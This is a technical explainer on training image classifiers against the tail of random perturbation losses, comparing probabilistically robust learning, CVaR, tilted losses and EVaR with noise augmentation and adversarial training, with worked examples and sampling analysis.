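# Training Neural Networks on the Tail of the Perturbation Loss: Probabilistically Robust Learning, Conditional Value-at-Risk and Tilted Losses

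## Average loss, worst-case loss and the range between them

Someone can usually make a neural network misclassify a photograph by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. The two standard remedies both change the training images. Noise augmentation adds random noise to each image, while adversarial training searches for the most damaging small change to each image and applies it. Some newer methods fall between the two and train on the tail of the random changes, for example the worst one per cent of what the noise might do to an image. Robey, Chamon and colleagues set out one of these methods, probabilistically robust learning (PRL), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022). They wanted a classifier that stays about as accurate as an ordinary one and still withstands nearly all small changes.

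### One image and its box

Many experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplane, cat and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers. In the usual experiment, each number can change independently by up to 8/255 of the full brightness range in either direction. The permitted changes form a 3,072-dimensional box whose centre, zero, leaves the photograph unchanged. This box is the perturbation set, Δ, and a single change δ is one point in it.

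A perturbation set specifies which changes are allowed, and a perturbation distribution also specifies how likely each change is. Robey and colleagues use the uniform distribution over the box, which gives each of the 3,072 numbers its own random shift between −8/255 and 8/255. Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size, would be another choice. The maximum loss over the box depends only on the set, but an average loss, or a claim such as "99 per cent of changes are harmless", has no meaning without a specified distribution.

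The loss is the penalty that training is meant to reduce. For each image, the network outputs a probability for every class, and the common cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the correct class's probability. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to lower the average loss on unaltered images. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the trained network classifies correctly.

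### The two end points

Write ℓ(f(x + δ), y) for the loss on image x, with correct label y, after the change δ. Noise augmentation minimises the expected loss when δ comes from the perturbation distribution r:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big]\Big]$$

In practice this means adding one fresh random δ to an image each time it comes up in training, which costs almost nothing. Adversarial training keeps the outer average over images and replaces the inner average with a maximum:

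$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

The tail methods replace that inner term with a quantile of the loss, an average over its tail, or an average that weights high losses exponentially.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) focuses on the second formula. Its appeal is that a small inner maximum for an image guarantees that no permitted change can fool the network on that image. But nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, because the loss has many separate peaks inside the box.

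### How an attacker searches

Mądry and colleagues approximate the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, increases the loss here. The search starts at a random point in the box. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image's 3,072 pixel values, which shows whether raising each value would raise the loss. It then moves every value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, returns any value that has left the box to the box's edge, and repeats. For CIFAR-10, they used seven steps of size 2, on a scale where the box extends 8 in each direction, and updated the weights on the resulting image. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so a seven-step search makes training take several times as much computation.

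When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, which gave them some reason to trust this simple search. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients would not find perturbations with much higher loss than those PGD finds.

However, that is a weak basis for testing an arbitrary network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two ways in which PGD fails. First, its fixed step size may suit one network but not another. Second, when a network is very confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. They found a published CIFAR-10 defence where this happened for almost every pixel value. Dividing the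 network's output scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, made PGD work again and revealed much lower robustness.

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that rescaling does not affect. The third, FAB, is an existing gradient-based attack of a different design. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, so vanishing gradients do not stop it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimal test for a new defence, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*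 (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark for its fixed settings and varied attacks.

Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after a specified attack has searched for perturbations that cause errors. An attack can miss such a perturbation even when one exists, so adversarial accuracy is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy. How tight the bound is depends on the attack, and it may be loose when PGD is the only one used.

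### What each end point costs

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. In a more recent comparison, *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a smaller network still drops from about 95% to about 84%. Robey and colleagues attribute the drop to training on the maximum loss over perturbations. This maximum does not depend on how rare a perturbation is, so training may give up accuracy on ordinary images to handle changes that would almost never arise by chance.

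In the same comparison, noise augmentation lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the resulting network has about 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Training on random points from the box gives little protection against other points from the same box. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this with a linear score, a weighted sum of the pixel values. An attacker shifts every pixel by the full permitted amount ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, so the small effects add up. Random shifts mostly cancel, and their expected effect is zero. If all 3,072 weights have the same size m, the attacker moves the score by 3,072εm, while uniform noise moves it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 32εm. The attack is therefore 96 standard deviations out, and no realistic amount of random sampling will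 produce it.

Experiments with real networks, which are nonlinear, gave the same result. Goodfellow and colleagues used a one-step gradient method to attack networks that classify handwritten digits. A network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, and one trained with uniform noise misclassified 90.4%. Adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%.

They also remarked that adversarial training can be seen as picking out the hard examples among noisy inputs. That almost describes the tail methods too, but adversarial training finds its hard examples by search, while PRL and its nearest relatives draw many random perturbations and concentrate on the worst. In the linear example, the worst one per cent of random draws begins at about 2.3 standard deviations, which is further out than the average draw but far short of 96.

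### Counting failures among random perturbations

The in-between methods need a measure of their own. For one image, the local error probability p is the probability that a random perturbation makes the classifier wrong:

$$p(x) = \mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim r}\big[f(x+\delta)\neq y\big]$$

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) had already proposed measuring robustness by a probability of this kind in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. Formal verification, the older approach, checks whether any harmful input exists. They argued that a network that steers a car will almost certainly have one, and that knowing this doesn't help the manufacturer judge how robust the network is. Most applications have some acceptable level of risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of failure is below that level.

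Robey and colleagues made this a goal for training. They fix a tail share ρ, the fraction of perturbations on which they will tolerate errors, and count an image as a success if p is at most ρ. Their quantile accuracy, ProbAcc(ρ), is the share of test images that succeed. They estimate it from 100 random perturbations per image. Five invented images show how the count works:

| Image | Correct when clean | Errors in 100 perturbations | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.01 |
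|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0 | success | success | success |
| B | yes | 1 | success | success | success |
| C | yes | 4 | success | success | failure |
| D | yes | 8 | success | failure | failure |
| E | no | 97 | failure | failure | failure |

Over all five images, ProbAcc is 80% at ρ = 0.1, 60% at ρ = 0.05 and 40% at ρ = 0.01.

Zhang and colleagues leave out images like E, which the network misclassifies before any noise is added, because they don't consider keeping a wrong answer under noise to be robustness. The same table then gives 100%, 75% and 50%. Their argument seems slightly beside the point, since the formula of Robey and colleagues compares each prediction with the correct label and E fails under it anyway. Leaving these images out shrinks the denominator, so losing clean accuracy no longer lowers the figure. Multiplying Zhang and colleagues' figure by clean accuracy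 (80% here) gives approximately the figure of Robey and colleagues. The two don't match exactly in general, because noise occasionally changes a wrong prediction to the right one.

One hundred perturbations is also a small sample. If the true p of image A were 0.001, a run of 100 would show no errors about nine times in ten. Webb and colleagues note that plain sampling needs impractically many samples when failures are rare, so they adapted a technique designed for rare events. An attacker avoids this problem by searching for a perturbation that causes an error instead of sampling at random. Even p = 0 does not guarantee that the image survives every change in the box, because errors on a set with zero volume do not add to p.

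### Older ways of tolerating rare failures

Robey and colleagues place their proposal in a long line of work that accepts rare failures in exchange for better performance the rest of the time. In operations research, the idea goes back to 1950s papers such as *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959). *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) describes a chance constraint as a requirement that a plan may break as long as the probability of a breach stays below a stated limit. For example, a planner who insists that a warehouse meet demand in every conceivable week has to build for the most extreme week, but may get by with a much smaller building if meeting demand in 95 weeks out of 100 is enough.

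PRL sets out to minimise a quantile of the loss, known in finance as value-at-risk. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk at the one per cent level is £1 million, it should lose more than that on at most one day in a hundred. PRL considers perturbations instead of days and classification loss instead of money. Robey and colleagues also borrow the usual substitute in finance, conditional value-at-risk, because it is easier to optimise.

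Smoothed analysis, the third precedent, comes from the study of algorithms. The simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice but takes exponential time on some contrived inputs. Average-case analysis gives a more favorable result, but for random inputs that may not resemble real ones. In *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, Spielman and Teng (2004) let an adversary choose any input, added a little Gaussian noise to it, and analyzed the expected running time. This measure lies between the two, since it becomes the worst case with no noise and the average case with overwhelming noise. They proved that a version of the simplex method runs in polynomial time by this measure, so one is unlikely to meet an input on which it is slow.

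The parallel between smoothed analysis and PRL is loose. Spielman and Teng average over the noise and take the maximum over inputs, whereas PRL takes a quantile over the noise and averages over inputs. A more important difference is that in smoothed analysis the noise arrives after the adversary has chosen an input, so it can disrupt a carefully constructed worst case. An attacker on an image classifier moves last and can choose the exact perturbation, including one from the share ρ that training ignored. Whether it is reasonable to ignore that share depends on whether the perturbations arise by chance, as with sensor noise, or come from an attacker.

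Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that adversarial examples and errors under random noise are two manifestations of the same phenomenon, so reducing a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples should also reduce its errors under noise. If they are right, adversarial training should also lower p, which would make it a stronger alternative to the tail methods on their own measure.

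The evidence needs to show whether the tail methods achieve a better combination of clean accuracy and robustness than adversarial training when both are tested on the same random perturbations. It also needs to show how much protection the tail methods give up against an attacker who searches the box for the worst perturbation.

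## The tail objectives defined and compared on one input

For an image x with label y and a perturbation δ drawn from the distribution r, the loss L = ℓ(f(x + δ), y) is a random number. A risk measure turns the distribution of L into a single number, such as its mean or maximum. The tail methods differ mainly in their risk measure, and the differences are easiest to see on a single image.

The simplest loss for this purpose is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right. Nobody trains on it directly, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere, but it makes every risk measure a function of the local error probability p. The mean loss, which noise augmentation minimises, is p.

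### Quantile loss and CVaR

The quantile loss is the smallest value that L exceeds on at most a share ρ of perturbations:

$$Q_\rho(L)=\inf\{u:\ \mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim r}[L>u]\le\rho\}$$

Robey and colleagues call the quantile loss the ρ-essential supremum. The maximum is the smallest number that bounds the loss everywhere in the box, while the ρ-essential supremum is the smallest number that the loss exceeds on at most a share ρ of the box. At ρ = 0 this is the essential supremum, the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability zero. Under the 0–1 loss, the quantile loss is 1 if p is above ρ and 0 otherwise. Its average over the test images is therefore one minus the quantile accuracy ProbAcc(ρ), so PRL would ideally minimise the quantile loss.

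The quantile loss doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond it are. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) does, since it is the average loss over the worst share ρ of perturbations. If L has a continuous distribution, this is the conditional average E[L | L ≥ Q_ρ(L)]. A second form works for any distribution and is the one PRL trains on:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho(L)=\min_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha+\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[(L-\alpha)_+\big]\Big\}$$

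Here (z)₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and α is a trial threshold. A small increase in α raises the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by P(L > α)/ρ times that amount. These effects balance when a share ρ of the losses lies above α, so the best α is the quantile loss. The second term then adds the average excess over that loss within the tail.

Under the 0–1 loss, the CVaR objective equals p/ρ at α = 0 and 1 at α = 1, so its minimum, CVaR, is min(p/ρ, 1). Averaging the losses at or above the quantile can give the wrong value. With p = 0.005 and ρ = 0.01, the quantile loss is 0, so this average includes every perturbation and equals the plain mean, 0.005. But half of the worst one per cent of perturbations are failures and half are harmless, so their average loss is 0.5.

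### Tilted loss, EVaR and two other rules

The tilted loss has no cut-off between the tail and the rest:

$$T_t(L)=\frac{1}{t}\ln\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[e^{tL}\big],\qquad t>0$$

The gradient of the tilted loss is a weighted average of the gradients at the individual perturbations, with weights proportional to exp(tL). At t = 5, a perturbation with loss 1 gets about 148 times the weight of one with loss 0. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for a finite set of losses, the tilted loss approaches their mean as t goes to 0 and their maximum as t goes to infinity. Under the 0–1 loss, it equals (1/t) ln(1 + p(eᵗ − 1)).

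Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) uses the tilted loss to bound the quantile loss. The Chernoff inequality states that, for any t > 0, the probability that L reaches a value u is at most E[exp(tL)]/exp(tu). Setting this bound equal to ρ and solving for u gives the tilted loss plus ln(1/ρ)/t. EVaR uses whichever t makes that sum smallest:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\rho(L)=\inf_{t>0}\Big\{T_t(L)+\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{1}{\rho}\Big\}$$

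Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *PRASS*, train image classifiers on the EVaR of the loss over perturbations.

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021) proposed another scale in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, the L^q norm of the loss over the perturbation distribution, (E[L^q])^(1/q). Setting q = 1 corresponds to random perturbations and q = ∞ to adversarial ones. Under the 0–1 loss, the norm is p^(1/q).

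The last rule is to draw k perturbations and keep the largest loss. Under the 0–1 loss, the expected value of this largest loss is the probability that at least one of the k draws causes an error, 1 − (1 − p)^k.

### The order of the bounds

For any loss distribution and any tail share between 0 and 1,

$$Q_\rho(L)\;\le\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho(L)\;\le\;\mathrm{EVaR}_\rho(L)\;\le\;\operatorname{ess\,sup} L$$

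Li and colleagues credit the first two inequalities to Ahmadi-Javid, who proposed EVaR in 2012. All three have short proofs.

The first follows from the second form of CVaR, where the best α is the quantile loss and the term added to it is never negative.

For the next one, let A be the worst share ρ of perturbations, so that CVaR is the average of L over A. (If several perturbations tie at the edge of the tail, A takes in only part of them.) The exponential function is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives the first step below. The second holds because A has probability ρ and exp(tL) is positive outside A too:

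$$e^{t\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho(L)}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tL}\mid A\big]\;\le\;\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tL}\big]$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that CVaR is at most T_t(L) + ln(1/ρ)/t for every t, including the t that defines EVaR.

Finally, the tilted loss can't exceed the essential supremum, so EVaR is at most the essential supremum plus ln(1/ρ)/t for every t > 0. The extra term goes to zero as t grows, so EVaR can't exceed the essential supremum either.

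### One image at three error rates

The table applies each rule to the 0–1 loss of an image with p = 0.001, 0.005 or 0.02. The tail share is ρ = 0.01, and the other settings are t = 5, q = 10 and k = 20.

| p | Mean | Quantile loss | CVaR | EVaR | Tilted loss | L^q norm | Worst of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.028 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.110 | 0.59 | 0.095 |
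| 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.275 | 0.68 | 0.332 |

Training depends on how far each objective's value falls when p falls. The mean falls by the same amount as p, however small p already is. Cutting p from 0.02 to 0.005 lowers the mean by only 0.015, much less than training could lower it on an image with p = 0.5.

The quantile loss changes only when the one per cent threshold is crossed. It falls from 1 to 0 between the bottom row and the middle row, and a further cut to 0.001 leaves the loss at 0.

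Under the 0-1 loss, when an image fails on less than 1% of perturbations, any further reduction in its failure rate lowers CVaR by 100 times as much as it lowers the mean. Above 1%, CVaR is constant, so an image that fails on half of all perturbations scores the same as one that fails on 2%. With cross-entropy, CVaR is no longer constant there, because the losses in the tail still vary in size.

The tilted loss and the worst of 20 are milder and have no threshold. For small p, the tilted loss grows about 29 times as fast as the mean and the worst of 20 grows about 20 times as fast. Both level off gradually as p rises.

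EVaR and the L^q norm fall mostly when the very last failures are removed. Every tenfold cut in p multiplies the norm by 0.79. EVaR is still 0.92 when p is half the tolerated share, and an image that fails on one perturbation in a million has an EVaR of about 0.38, compared with a CVaR of 0.0001.

EVaR depends on the entire loss distribution, while CVaR depends only on the tail, and *PRASS* presents this as an advantage of EVaR. In this example, however, the extra sensitivity is to failures far rarer than the tolerated share, which makes EVaR a stricter objective and a looser bound on the quantile loss than CVaR.

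### Why training uses CVaR instead of the quantile loss

The step in the quantile column suggests that the 0–1 quantile loss is hard to minimize. A small change to the network usually leaves this loss unchanged, which gives no gradient to train on. A smooth loss such as cross-entropy removes the step, but the quantile loss still isn't convex.

The quantile loss is not convex in the underlying losses. Suppose one network fails on 0.6% of perturbations and another fails on a different 0.6%, with a loss of 1 for each failure. With ρ = 0.01, both have a quantile loss of 0. Averaging their losses at each perturbation gives a loss of 0.5 on 1.2% of perturbations, so the quantile loss of the average is 0.5. If the quantile loss were convex, this value could not exceed 0, the average of the two networks' quantile losses. CVaR meets the convexity condition in this example, since it is 0.6 for each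 network and 0.5 for the averaged loss.

CVaR is always convex in the loss L because (L − α)₊ is convex in L and α together, and minimising a jointly convex function over one of its arguments leaves a convex function of the other. The mean, the tilted loss with positive t, EVaR and the L^q norm are also convex in the loss, so the quantile loss is the only objective here that isn't. Robey and colleagues choose CVaR because it is known to be the tightest convex upper bound on the quantile loss.

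However, convexity in the loss does not make the whole training problem convex, because a deep network's loss is not a convex function of its weights. PRL's inner problem is still easy, since finding the best α for an image is a convex problem in one variable for any network, unlike the search in adversarial training.

A tighter bound isn't necessarily easier to train on. Li and colleagues propose a tilted value-at-risk that always lies between the quantile loss and EVaR. Under the 0–1 loss it equals the quantile loss, so it has the same step.

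### The opponent in each objective

In adversarial training, an imagined opponent picks the single worst perturbation. In the tail objectives, the opponent instead chooses a new distribution of perturbations, with limits on how far it may depart from r. The opponent multiplies the probability of each δ by a factor w(δ), and these factors must average to 1 under r.

For CVaR, the limit is a cap on each factor:

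$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho(L)=\max_{w}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}[w(\delta)L]\;:\;0\le w\le \tfrac{1}{\rho},\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}[w(\delta)]=1\Big\}$$

With ρ = 0.01, the opponent can make no perturbation more than 100 times as likely as before. Its best choice is to make the worst one per cent of perturbations 100 times as likely and give the rest zero probability, so the expected loss equals the tail average. The opponent must still spread its probability over at least one per cent of the box, whereas an attacker needs only one point.

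For the tilted loss, the opponent may choose any factors but pays for them:

$$T_t(L)=\max_{w}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}[w(\delta)L]-\frac{1}{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}[w(\delta)\ln w(\delta)]\Big\}$$

The last expectation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A larger t reduces the penalty for moving away from r. In the table's middle row, the opponent's best move is to raise the share of failures from 0.5% to about 43%. The average loss is then 0.43, and subtracting the penalty of 0.32 leaves 0.11.

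EVaR limits the divergence from r instead of penalizing it. It is the worst average loss over all distributions with divergence at most ln(1/ρ), or about 4.6 for ρ = 0.01. Any set of factors that satisfies CVaR's cap also satisfies this limit, which proves again that CVaR is at most EVaR. The limit also allows much more concentration on rare events. For the image that fails once in a million perturbations, the worst-case distribution puts 38% of its probability on the failures, a 380,000-fold increase that CVaR's cap would rule out.

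Keeping the worst of k draws also caps the factors, in this case at k. The worst draw lands in a given region only if at least one of the k draws does, and the probability of that is at most k times the probability for a single draw. The expected worst loss over 20 draws is therefore at most CVaR with ρ = 0.05. The L^q norm has a similar form, but with a limit on a norm of the factors instead of on each factor.

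In the linear example of the previous section, the attacker shifted the score by 96 standard deviations of the random noise. If the loss is that score and its noise is roughly normal, the quantile loss at ρ = 0.01 lies 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, CVaR 2.7 and EVaR 3.0. The expected worst of 20 draws lies 1.9 above it. In this example, the differences among these objectives are very small compared with their distance from the attacker's result.

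### Tails over perturbations and tails over training examples

Most earlier work with these formulas took the tail over something else. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, introduced a training method known as TERM. They computed one loss per training example, without perturbations, and tilted across the N examples:

$$\frac{1}{t}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{t\,\ell_i}\Big)$$

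A positive t gives more weight to the examples the model handles worst, which can help a neglected subgroup or a rare class. A negative t gives them less weight, which is useful if the worst examples are wrong. In one experiment, Li and colleagues predicted the biological activity of chemical compounds after replacing 40% of the training targets with random numbers. On clean test data, ordinary training had an error of 2.83 and TERM with t = −2 had an error of 1.10, close to the 1.07 of a model trained only on the clean examples. They noted that these outliers were random and left adversarial forms of robustness to future work.

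The two kinds of tail can disagree completely. Suppose network A fails on exactly 1% of perturbations of every image. Network B fails on every perturbation of 1% of the images and never fails on the rest. Both have a mean error of 1%. With a tail share of 0.01:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR over perturbations, then the average over images | 1 | 0.01 |
| Mean over perturbations, then CVaR over images | 0.01 | 1 |

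PRL computes the first row, where network B does better. It gives no extra weight to images that the network always gets wrong, since each image counts once in an ordinary average. Someone worried about a neglected group of images would want the second row.

Training can also combine a search for the worst perturbation with extra weight on the worst-performing group. Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network averaged 51% adversarial accuracy but reached only about 23% on its worst class. They kept the attack on each image but sampled difficult classes more often, which raised accuracy on the worst class to 32% and lowered the average by about one percentage point. They relate their method to CVaR, but the tail here is over classes.

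A result about the tilted loss therefore may not apply to perturbations. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, bound the gap between training and test performance for negative t, with the tilt over training examples. With the tilt over perturbations, a negative t would give less weight to the most harmful changes to an image, while these methods are meant to give them more.

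### Is ρ easier to interpret than t or q?

Robey and colleagues describe ρ as the share of perturbations that a user is willing to get wrong, and argue that t and q have no clear relationship to the robustness of the trained network.

The first half of this is right for the quantile loss under 0–1 loss. But PRL trains on the average CVaR over images, where the link is weaker. Under the 0–1 loss with ρ = 0.01, an average CVaR of 0.5 could mean that every image has p = 0.005 and so meets the one per cent tolerance, or that half the images never fail and the other half always do.

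The second half seems overstated. With cross-entropy, a network can misclassify an image only if it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so every failure has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Each rule then yields a guarantee for a single image:

- A CVaR below 0.69 at ρ = 0.01 implies that p is below 0.01.
- A tilted loss below 0.054 at t = 5 implies the same, by a sharper form of the Chernoff inequality that Li and colleagues prove for non-negative losses.
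- So does an L^q norm below 0.437 at q = 10, by Markov's inequality.

So t and q do control the error probability. But ρ has the advantage that it is already a share and keeps its meaning when the loss changes. If every loss doubled, ρ could stay the same, but t would have to be halved to have the same effect.

A fixed t also doesn't correspond to a single ρ, so a method that uses the same t for every image effectively applies a different tail share to each. Li and colleagues show that minimising EVaR amounts to minimising the tilted loss at some t that depends only implicitly on ρ. In the 0–1 example with ρ = 0.01, the t that defines EVaR is about 8.0 for the image with p = 0.001 and 7.8 for the one with p = 0.005. For p = 0.02, no finite t is optimal.

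The advantage of ρ may be small in practice. Robey and colleagues chose ρ, t and q by cross-validation in their experiments, and Li and colleagues had also chosen a positive t by trying eight values between 0.1 and 200. If the best ρ for training differs from the tolerance a user has in mind, ρ is a tuning parameter like t and q.

### Where the conventions conflict

Comparing the papers requires checking what the subscript on CVaR means. Robey and colleagues index the quantile loss by the share of perturbations it ignores and CVaR by one minus that share, so their CVaR₀.₉₅ is the average loss over the worst 5%.

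The notation in *PRASS* is inconsistent in a way that could change the training objective. Its definition of EVaR divides by the subscript, as if this were the tail share, but the training objective uses the subscript 1 − γ with a small γ. Read literally, γ = 0.01 gives a tail share of 0.99 instead of 0.01. For the image with p = 0.005, EVaR would then be about 0.018, which is not far from the mean, instead of 0.92. The intended tail share is almost certainly γ, because the paper also states that its EVaR approaches the essential supremum as γ goes to 0, and that is true only if the tail share is γ.

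Robey and colleagues first introduce the quantile loss with a strict inequality, requiring the loss to stay within the bound with probability greater than 1 − ρ. No bound can satisfy this at ρ = 0. Their formal definition, used here, avoids the problem.

At ρ = 1, the same definition makes the quantile loss the smallest loss over the perturbations, while CVaR becomes the mean loss. They say the two are equal in this case, but this is true only if the loss is constant over the perturbations. They also say that PRL at ρ = 1 is noise augmentation, which matches CVaR.

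Their claim about ρ = 1/2 has a similar flaw. They write that PRL reduces to noise augmentation at this value if the perturbation distribution r is symmetric. But the mean and median of the loss would have to be equal, and a symmetric r doesn't ensure that. With p = 0.02, the median 0–1 loss is 0 and the mean is 0.02.

As Robey and colleagues point out, the scales for t and q run from noise augmentation to the essential supremum, rather than from ordinary training to adversarial training. The essential supremum can be smaller than the maximum. The two are equal if the loss varies continuously with the perturbation and the distribution is uniform over the box, because any point with a high loss then has a small region around it where the loss is nearly as high.

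## Estimating a tail from sampled perturbations

These objectives are all defined over the whole perturbation distribution, but training can only sample finitely many perturbations. For the mean loss, one draw per image is enough. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, point out that the gradient at a single random perturbation is correct on average. One draw gives a very rough estimate for one image, but the errors cancel over a large training set. An image's failure on one perturbation in a thousand also adds so little to the mean that estimating its contribution badly does no harm.

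Neither point holds for the tail. With a single sample, the worst draw is the only draw, so CVaR training reduces to noise augmentation for any ρ. Images on which the network is nearly robust do matter, because CVaR gives more weight to their rare failures.

### One PRL update

The algorithm of Robey and colleagues gives each image in a minibatch its own trial threshold α and proceeds as follows:

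1. Draw M perturbations of the image from r and compute the losses ℓ₁ to ℓ_M.
2. Compute the slope of the CVaR objective with respect to α, and move α a step downhill.
3. Repeat both steps T times, with new perturbations each time and the network's weights fixed.
4. Update the weights, using only those of the last M losses that lie above α.

The slope in the second step is

$$g_\alpha=1-\frac{1}{\rho M}\,\#\{k:\ \ell_k\ge\alpha\}$$

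where # counts the losses that reach α. If more than a share ρ of them do, the slope is negative and α rises. If fewer do, α falls. The gradient for the weights, which the algorithm then averages over the minibatch, is

$$g_\theta=\frac{1}{\rho M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\nabla_\theta\,(\ell_k-\alpha)_+$$

Suppose ρ = 0.2 and ten perturbations of an image have losses of 0.3, 0.1, 1.4, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 2.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5. The worst 20% are 1.4 and 2.2, so α should end up between 0.9 and 1.4. The table starts α at 0 and uses a step size of 1, as Robey and colleagues did. To keep the arithmetic simple, it uses the same ten losses at every step.

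| Step | α before | Losses that reach α | Slope | α after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

With α at 1, the two highest losses each get a weight of 1/(0.2 × 10), or one half, and the other eight get none. The training step therefore uses the average gradient of the losses at the two worst perturbations. The estimated CVaR is 1 + (0.4 + 1.2)/2 = 1.8, which is the average of 1.4 and 2.2. Averaging without a threshold would give each of the ten draws a weight of one tenth.

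The first step overshoots so far that α is still above every loss after the second, and the image would contribute nothing to an update made after either step. After three or four steps, only the loss of 2.2 contributes, with half weight.

A smaller ρ makes the overshoot worse, because the first step from zero takes α to 1/ρ − 1. For ρ = 0.01, α jumps to 99 and then falls by 1 per step, so after twenty steps it would still be at 80, far above any ordinary cross-entropy loss. This may not have happened in the experiments, since the published listing gives no starting value for α, and a program might scale the step differently or keep α from one epoch to the next. Robey and colleagues mention that training can be unstable when ρ is small.

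For a fixed set of losses, one can sort them and average the highest ρM, without taking gradient steps on α. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, estimate CVaR from a minibatch this way, though their tail is over training examples instead of perturbations. They note that an earlier method, which trains on the k highest losses in each batch, uses essentially the same estimator.

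### When the tail holds less than one sample

If ρM is below 1, there is no whole sample to average. The sampled version of the CVaR objective is

$$\alpha+\frac{1}{\rho M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}(\ell_k-\alpha)_+$$

When α lies between the second-largest loss and the largest, only one term of the sum is positive, so the objective's slope in α is 1 − 1/(ρM). If ρM is at most 1, this slope is zero or negative. The slope is even lower for smaller α, because more losses lie above the threshold, and it is 1 when α exceeds the largest loss. So the objective reaches its minimum when α equals the largest loss. The sum is zero there, so the minimum value is the largest loss itself.

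CVaR's cap on the opponent's weights leads to the same answer. In Levy and colleagues' formulation, no loss in a sample of M can have a weight above 1/(ρM). Once that cap reaches 1, the opponent can put all the weight on the worst loss.

When fully minimised, CVaR with M samples is the same as worst-of-M training for every ρ up to 1/M. With M = 20, ρ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05 therefore give the same objective. The probability that all 20 draws miss the worst 1% of perturbations is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, and the worst of the 20 is on average about 5% from the top of the distribution.

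The table shows the effect on an image with p = 0.005. Under the 0–1 loss, its true CVaR at ρ = 0.01 is 0.5.

| M | ρM | Chance of no draw in the worst 1% | Average sample CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 82% | 0.095 |
| 100 | 1 | 37% | 0.39 |
| 200 | 2 | 13% | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 10 | below 0.01% | 0.498 |

It takes 299 draws to have a 95% chance of hitting the worst one per cent even once.

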